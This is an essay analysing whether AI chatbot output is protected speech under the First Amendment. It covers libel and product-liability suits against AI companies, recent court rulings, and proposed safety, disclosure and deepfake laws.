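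Salib's examples of AI as a tool range from correcting an essay's spelling to dictating, through a hidden earpiece, everything a performance artist says for a month. But he points out that courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to limits on tools and media, as they did with limits on loudspeakers and cable television and with a ban on sleeping in parks that stopped a protest about homelessness. To pass, such a limit must also leave people other ways to communicate.

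Salib's inference depends on the kind of law at issue. The rules in his examples applied regardless of what the speaker said. The cable rules faced intermediate scrutiny because, in a phrase he quotes, they depended on "the manner in which speakers transmit their messages". A law that forbids chatbots to help with essays about abortion depends on the message. If a state ordered the makers of word processors to block the same essays, few people would call that a neutral rule about tools, even though writers could still write by hand. These precedents support intermediate scrutiny for a privacy rule that incidentally limits AI, but they do not show that intermediate scrutiny is enough for a rule about what AI may write.

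Salib could answer that the chatbot's words are not yet the user's when the rule takes effect, so the rule does not restrict the user's own message. This is plausible when someone asks a question and reads the answer, but much less so when someone pastes in a finished essay and the chatbot refuses to correct it because of the essay's subject.

The inference to full protection also has a gap, because courts do not apply strict scrutiny to every law about a protected medium. Volokh and colleagues take their language about social media from *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law barring registered sex offenders from social networking sites. The Court assumed that the law was content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny, but still found the ban far too broad. Under the same approach, courts would apply strict scrutiny to a rule that restricted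 writing with AI about a particular subject, and intermediate scrutiny to one that limited use of the tool whatever the subject.

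## What protection would mean for lawsuits and AI laws

If AI output is protected speech, people can still sue over the harm it does, but the First Amendment affects what they must prove. A state can make a manufacturer pay for an injury from a defective ladder even if the manufacturer was careful. It has much less freedom to hold a careful speaker liable for harm caused by speech. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court required public officials suing for libel to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Lawsuits over protected output will therefore often depend on what the AI company knew and what it could have done.

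Volokh worked this out in his 2024 essay, which Lemley and Henderson did not co-write.

### Libel

Suppose an employer looks up a job applicant and the search engine's AI summary falsely says she was convicted of fraud. Volokh thinks the applicant may have a libel claim, since showing a false statement to one other person counts as publication. Some lawyers object that a program that predicts the next word asserts nothing, and compare it to a Ouija board or Scrabble tiles drawn from a bag. Volokh replies that the test in libel law is whether the words would reasonably appear to state a fact. AI companies encourage people to read the output as factual, for example when OpenAI advertises ChatGPT's high scores on bar exams.

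He also thinks a warning about errors doesn't protect the company. Users who accept the warning may give up their own claims, but they can't give up the applicant's. A newspaper that calls John Smith a child molester is liable even if it adds that this might be inaccurate, and people who repeat a rumour are usually liable even if they call it one.

A Georgia court gave warnings more weight in May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts how a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT wrongly indicated that Walters, a spokesman for the foundation, was accused of embezzling its funds. Walters sued OpenAI and lost. According to a commentary from AEI, a think tank, the judge relied partly on OpenAI's repeated warnings and held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position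 would not have taken the output as fact.

Riehl had unusually good reasons for doubt, though. ChatGPT's output had included warnings that it could not open his link and had no information about the period in question, and he found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The employer reading a search summary gets no such specific warning. The decision is still less favourable to victims than Volokh's account, because Volokh would ask how an average reader would take the words.

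The judge also found that Walters had not proved fault, and here Volokh agrees that plaintiffs will often struggle, because usually nobody at the company knows when a chatbot invents a crime. Volokh's solution is for the victim to report the falsehood to the company. If the company then takes no reasonable steps to stop it and the chatbot repeats it, the company's knowledge and inaction would probably amount to actual malice. Private individuals may sometimes need to prove only negligence. Volokh compares this to a claim over a badly designed product, which depends on whether the company could have reduced the risk with a reasonable alternative design.

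The notice rule gives a public figure no remedy for the first false statement, however damaging. It may also be hard to say what steps are reasonable, since a model can word the same falsehood in many ways. Volokh accepts that much will depend on the facts of each case.

AI companies might also invoke Section 230, a federal statute that shields online services from liability for information provided by someone else. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network. Volokh thinks the statute doesn't help AI companies because their programs compose the output, rather than quoting it as a search engine does when it displays a line from someone's website. The model learned its words from other people's writing, but so did every human author, and Volokh says he would be responsible for a libellous post even if he had copied each word from a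 different web page.

### Bad advice and help for criminals

The law is less settled when output injures someone physically. In Volokh's main precedent, a federal appeals court rejected claims against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia that allegedly gave misleading information on how to recognise the deadliest species. The court relied partly on the First Amendment, but left open liability for fraudulent, intentional or malicious misrepresentation. Volokh infers that an AI company might be liable for false medical advice if it knew its program was giving that advice and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

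The mushroom case may protect AI companies less than Volokh suggests, because the publisher in that case had neither written nor edited the book. Volokh himself argues, in discussing Section 230, that an AI company provides its chatbot's words itself, which makes the company look more like the book's author than its publisher.

Accurate information can also do harm, for instance when a chatbot explains how to build a bomb or pick a lock. Volokh calls it a "difficult and unresolved question" whether the First Amendment protects such speech. He would apply the same rule to AI companies as to other publishers. He thinks they are unlikely to be liable for negligently publishing information that helps a criminal, but could be liable for doing so knowingly. If the law required a purpose of helping criminals, AI companies would almost always avoid liability, because their employees rarely have that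 purpose.

### What the courts have decided so far

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over the death of the fourteen-year-old boy, came closest to a ruling on whether output is speech. The company asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case before any evidence had been heard, and in May 2025 she refused. The Free Speech Center at MTSU and Eric Goldman's blog, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, report that she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech, but let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson prefer to base protection for AI output on that right.

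Conway also let the mother sue under product liability law over defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks, but not over "ideas or expressions within the app". Goldman, a law professor, thinks this distinction fails because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it does. His objection is fair for a claim that the chatbot encouraged suicide, which depends on its words, but weaker for age checks, which a court can assess without reading any conversations. Goldman also argued that the government could not require age checks online at all, but he wrote before the Supreme Court upheld them for sexual material in *Paxton*.

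Goldman also objects to Conway's statement that the company had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech. Goldman thinks speech is just that, words strung together. The company sought permission for an immediate appeal, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes the free speech group's brief in support, but no appeals court settled the question. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case ended in a settlement without a definitive answer.

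No later decision appears to supply one, but a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University could. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, the widow of one victim alleges that the accused student asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate. The student has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the student's plans and had no duty to warn, as Law360 reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

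The court might not need to decide whether ChatGPT's answers are speech, because the case could end if OpenAI owed the victims no duty under Florida law. The claim that OpenAI should have alerted someone is partly about what it did with information it received, and a duty to report a threat would not restrict what ChatGPT tells its users. The claim that ChatGPT helped plan the attack raises the free speech issue more directly. On Volokh's account, it would matter a great deal whether OpenAI knew what the student was doing, since an answer about busy times is harmless for almost everyone who asks.

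### Speakers in one case and bystanders in another

Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, accuse AI companies of claiming a speaker's rights when a state regulates them and disowning their output when someone sues. Elon Musk's xAI told a federal court in Colorado that every choice in building its chatbot Grok is an expressive act, but when Grok praised Hitler, the company blamed a code update independent of the model. Google told American courts for two decades that its search results are its own opinion, but answered a libel suit over an AI summary by saying that the system merely summarised the web.

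Some of Stanger and Schneier's examples are less damning than others. When OpenAI was sued over a sixteen-year-old's suicide, it pleaded the First Amendment and also argued that the boy had got around ChatGPT's safeguards. Those defences are compatible, as a newspaper can claim free speech and still deny that an article caused a death. Stanger and Schneier also say that Conway accepted neither of Character Technologies' main arguments, but they overlook her ruling that the company could assert its users' rights. Google's position is harder to defend because it claimed more responsibility for ranking other people's pages than for a paragraph its own software had written.

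Volokh would also give AI companies a publisher's liabilities along with a publisher's rights. He reads Section 230 as ruling out the defence that a chatbot's words came from the web. Stanger and Schneier want a much stricter rule. They call words that nobody chose a product, and they would make companies liable for a system's output unless a person adopts it as their own. If a chatbot libels a senator for the first time, they would hold the company responsible, while Volokh would generally ask whether the company had known about the false statement and failed to act.

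Basing protection on listeners' rights complicates their objection, because a company can consistently say that it didn't choose the words and that its users have a right to read them. Goldman noticed that the company in *Garcia* gained a tactical advantage by relying on its users' rights. It avoided saying whether it was publishing anything, so it could still argue that it was not a publisher. A court can prevent this by deciding separately who is responsible for the output, since recognizing listeners' rights doesn't require it to release the company from liability.

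### A law against help with chemical weapons

Lawsuits mostly come after someone has suffered harm, and some legislators would rather prevent the harm. A state might, for example, fine any AI company whose system materially helps a user make a chemical weapon. Salib wrote mainly with such safety laws in mind, and he worries that full protection for AI output would endanger them.

The law is content-based, because whether it applies depends on what the output explains. If the output is fully protected, the law faces strict scrutiny. The state could easily show a compelling interest in preventing a chemical attack, but it would also have to show that no measure restricting less speech would protect people as well. The company might argue that the state could control the sale of ingredients or prosecute people who make weapons, and that much of the chemistry is already in libraries. The state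 could reply that ingredient controls miss substitutes, that prosecution may come too late, and that a novice can't ask a textbook why the last attempt failed.

The state's reply seems strong enough if "material help" excludes general science and information that is easy to find elsewhere. Such a law also has some precedent. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, even where the help consisted of speech. That case concerned people working with designated foreign groups, so it doesn't settle how the Court would treat a chatbot answering a stranger. But it shows that a law addressing deadly violence can survive demanding review.

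The incitement test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) would be much harder to meet. In that case, the Court reversed a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for a speech at a rally and held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent isn't advocating a crime, the user may need weeks to follow the instructions, and usually nobody at the company wants an attack. The law would be nearly useless if the state could punish only incitement.

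*Brandenburg* is a poor fit, however, because it concerns persuasion and the danger here comes from technical help. Even if the output isn't incitement, a law restricting it can survive strict scrutiny. Courts have also sometimes treated instructions differently from advocacy. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers. That concession makes the decision less useful to a plaintiff suing an AI company, but the court did not require the murder to be imminent.

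Salib's two tests are easier for a law to pass than strict scrutiny. For people who only want to read AI output, he uses a test from *Mandel*, which the chemical weapons law easily passes because the state's reason is legitimate and genuine. For people who use AI as a tool for their own speech, he would apply intermediate scrutiny. The law would probably pass this test too, if a court agreed to apply it to a content-based law. The state has an important interest in public safety, and a chemist who can't get help with a nerve agent can still write about chemistry in other ways.

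A narrow law would therefore probably survive under either Salib's approach or strict scrutiny. The difference would be clearer if the state banned all "dangerous chemical information". A chatbot could no longer tell a doctor how nerve agents affect the body, or a historian how armies used them in the First World War. A court might uphold this ban under Salib's most lenient test, because the state's reason is genuine. It might strike the ban down under intermediate scrutiny for restricting substantially more speech than necessary, and almost certainly would under strict scrutiny. Full protection would force legislators to write safety laws more precisely, which is a drawback if nobody can say in advance which answers are dangerous.

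A model's developers can't foresee every answer, so a large fine for each mistake might lead them to block even ordinary chemistry questions. A legislature could reduce this risk by punishing only companies that knew of the danger or failed to take reasonable precautions. This would bring the statute closer to Volokh's account of private lawsuits.

### Disclosure rules

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson allow that some disclosure requirements may be constitutional, which fits the importance they give to listeners. If output is protected mainly for its value to readers, requiring a notice that a machine wrote it takes nothing away from them and may help them judge what they read. And unlike a human speaker, who would normally object strongly to being made to say something, a chatbot has no objection.

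The case for requiring disclosure is weaker when AI output has become a person's own speech. A state might require a chatbot to tell users that it is not human, or require a campaigner to label every leaflet that she drafted with AI and then rewrote. The leaflet rule would make her say something about her own message. Volokh and colleagues have more reason to be suspicious of that rule, because they think users have a right to use AI to speak.

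Stanger and Schneier want compulsory disclosure for machine-generated political communication, so that citizens know when no person chose the words. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate spending but upheld requirements that certain political advertisements identify who paid for them. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it held that California probably could not make pregnancy centres that opposed abortion tell clients about state-funded abortions. A plain statement that a machine wrote a message is easier to defend than a warning that the message's views are unreliable.

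### Minnesota's ban on AI-made nude images

The argument over fault has already reached a federal appeals court. A Minnesota law that took effect on August 1, 2026 bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users make realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photo. According to Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, the state attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company lets someone use a service that makes such images.

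xAI sued in late July, calling the law an overbroad, content-based restriction on speech. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported that the US Justice Department filed in its support. On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case went on. He found that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, and that the public interest favoured the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Days later he also refused to suspend the law during an appeal.

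The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, suspended the state's nudification law on October 2, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). When courts decide whether to suspend a law, they usually consider both a party's chance of winning and the harm to each side. The order therefore doesn't establish that AI images are protected speech or that Minnesota's law is unconstitutional. The appeal was still pending in early November.

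The Minnesota Attorney General's Office stressed in its brief to the district court that xAI had challenged the law as a whole before anyone had enforced it. To win such a challenge, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. That will be difficult if most of the images the law covers are unprotected. Volokh thinks sexual images of people who haven't consented may well be unprotected, since some courts have upheld, on privacy grounds, bans on sharing real photographs of that kind.

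But even for unprotected images, Volokh would hold a developer liable only if it knew that people were using its product to make them and failed to take reasonable measures. Kosseff describes Minnesota's law as imposing strict liability, under which a company can be liable without such fault. xAI says its image generator has "rigorous protections" against making these pictures, and it has begun suing users who allegedly evade them. A court applying Volokh's rule would have to examine how good those protections are, but they would be no defence under strict liability.

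The Los Angeles bookseller in *Smith v. California* won on similar grounds, even though obscenity has no First Amendment protection. Minnesota could answer that a bookseller can't read everything on his shelves, whereas an AI company can run every image through a filter before a user sees it. The strength of that answer may depend on how often the filters fail and how many lawful images they block.
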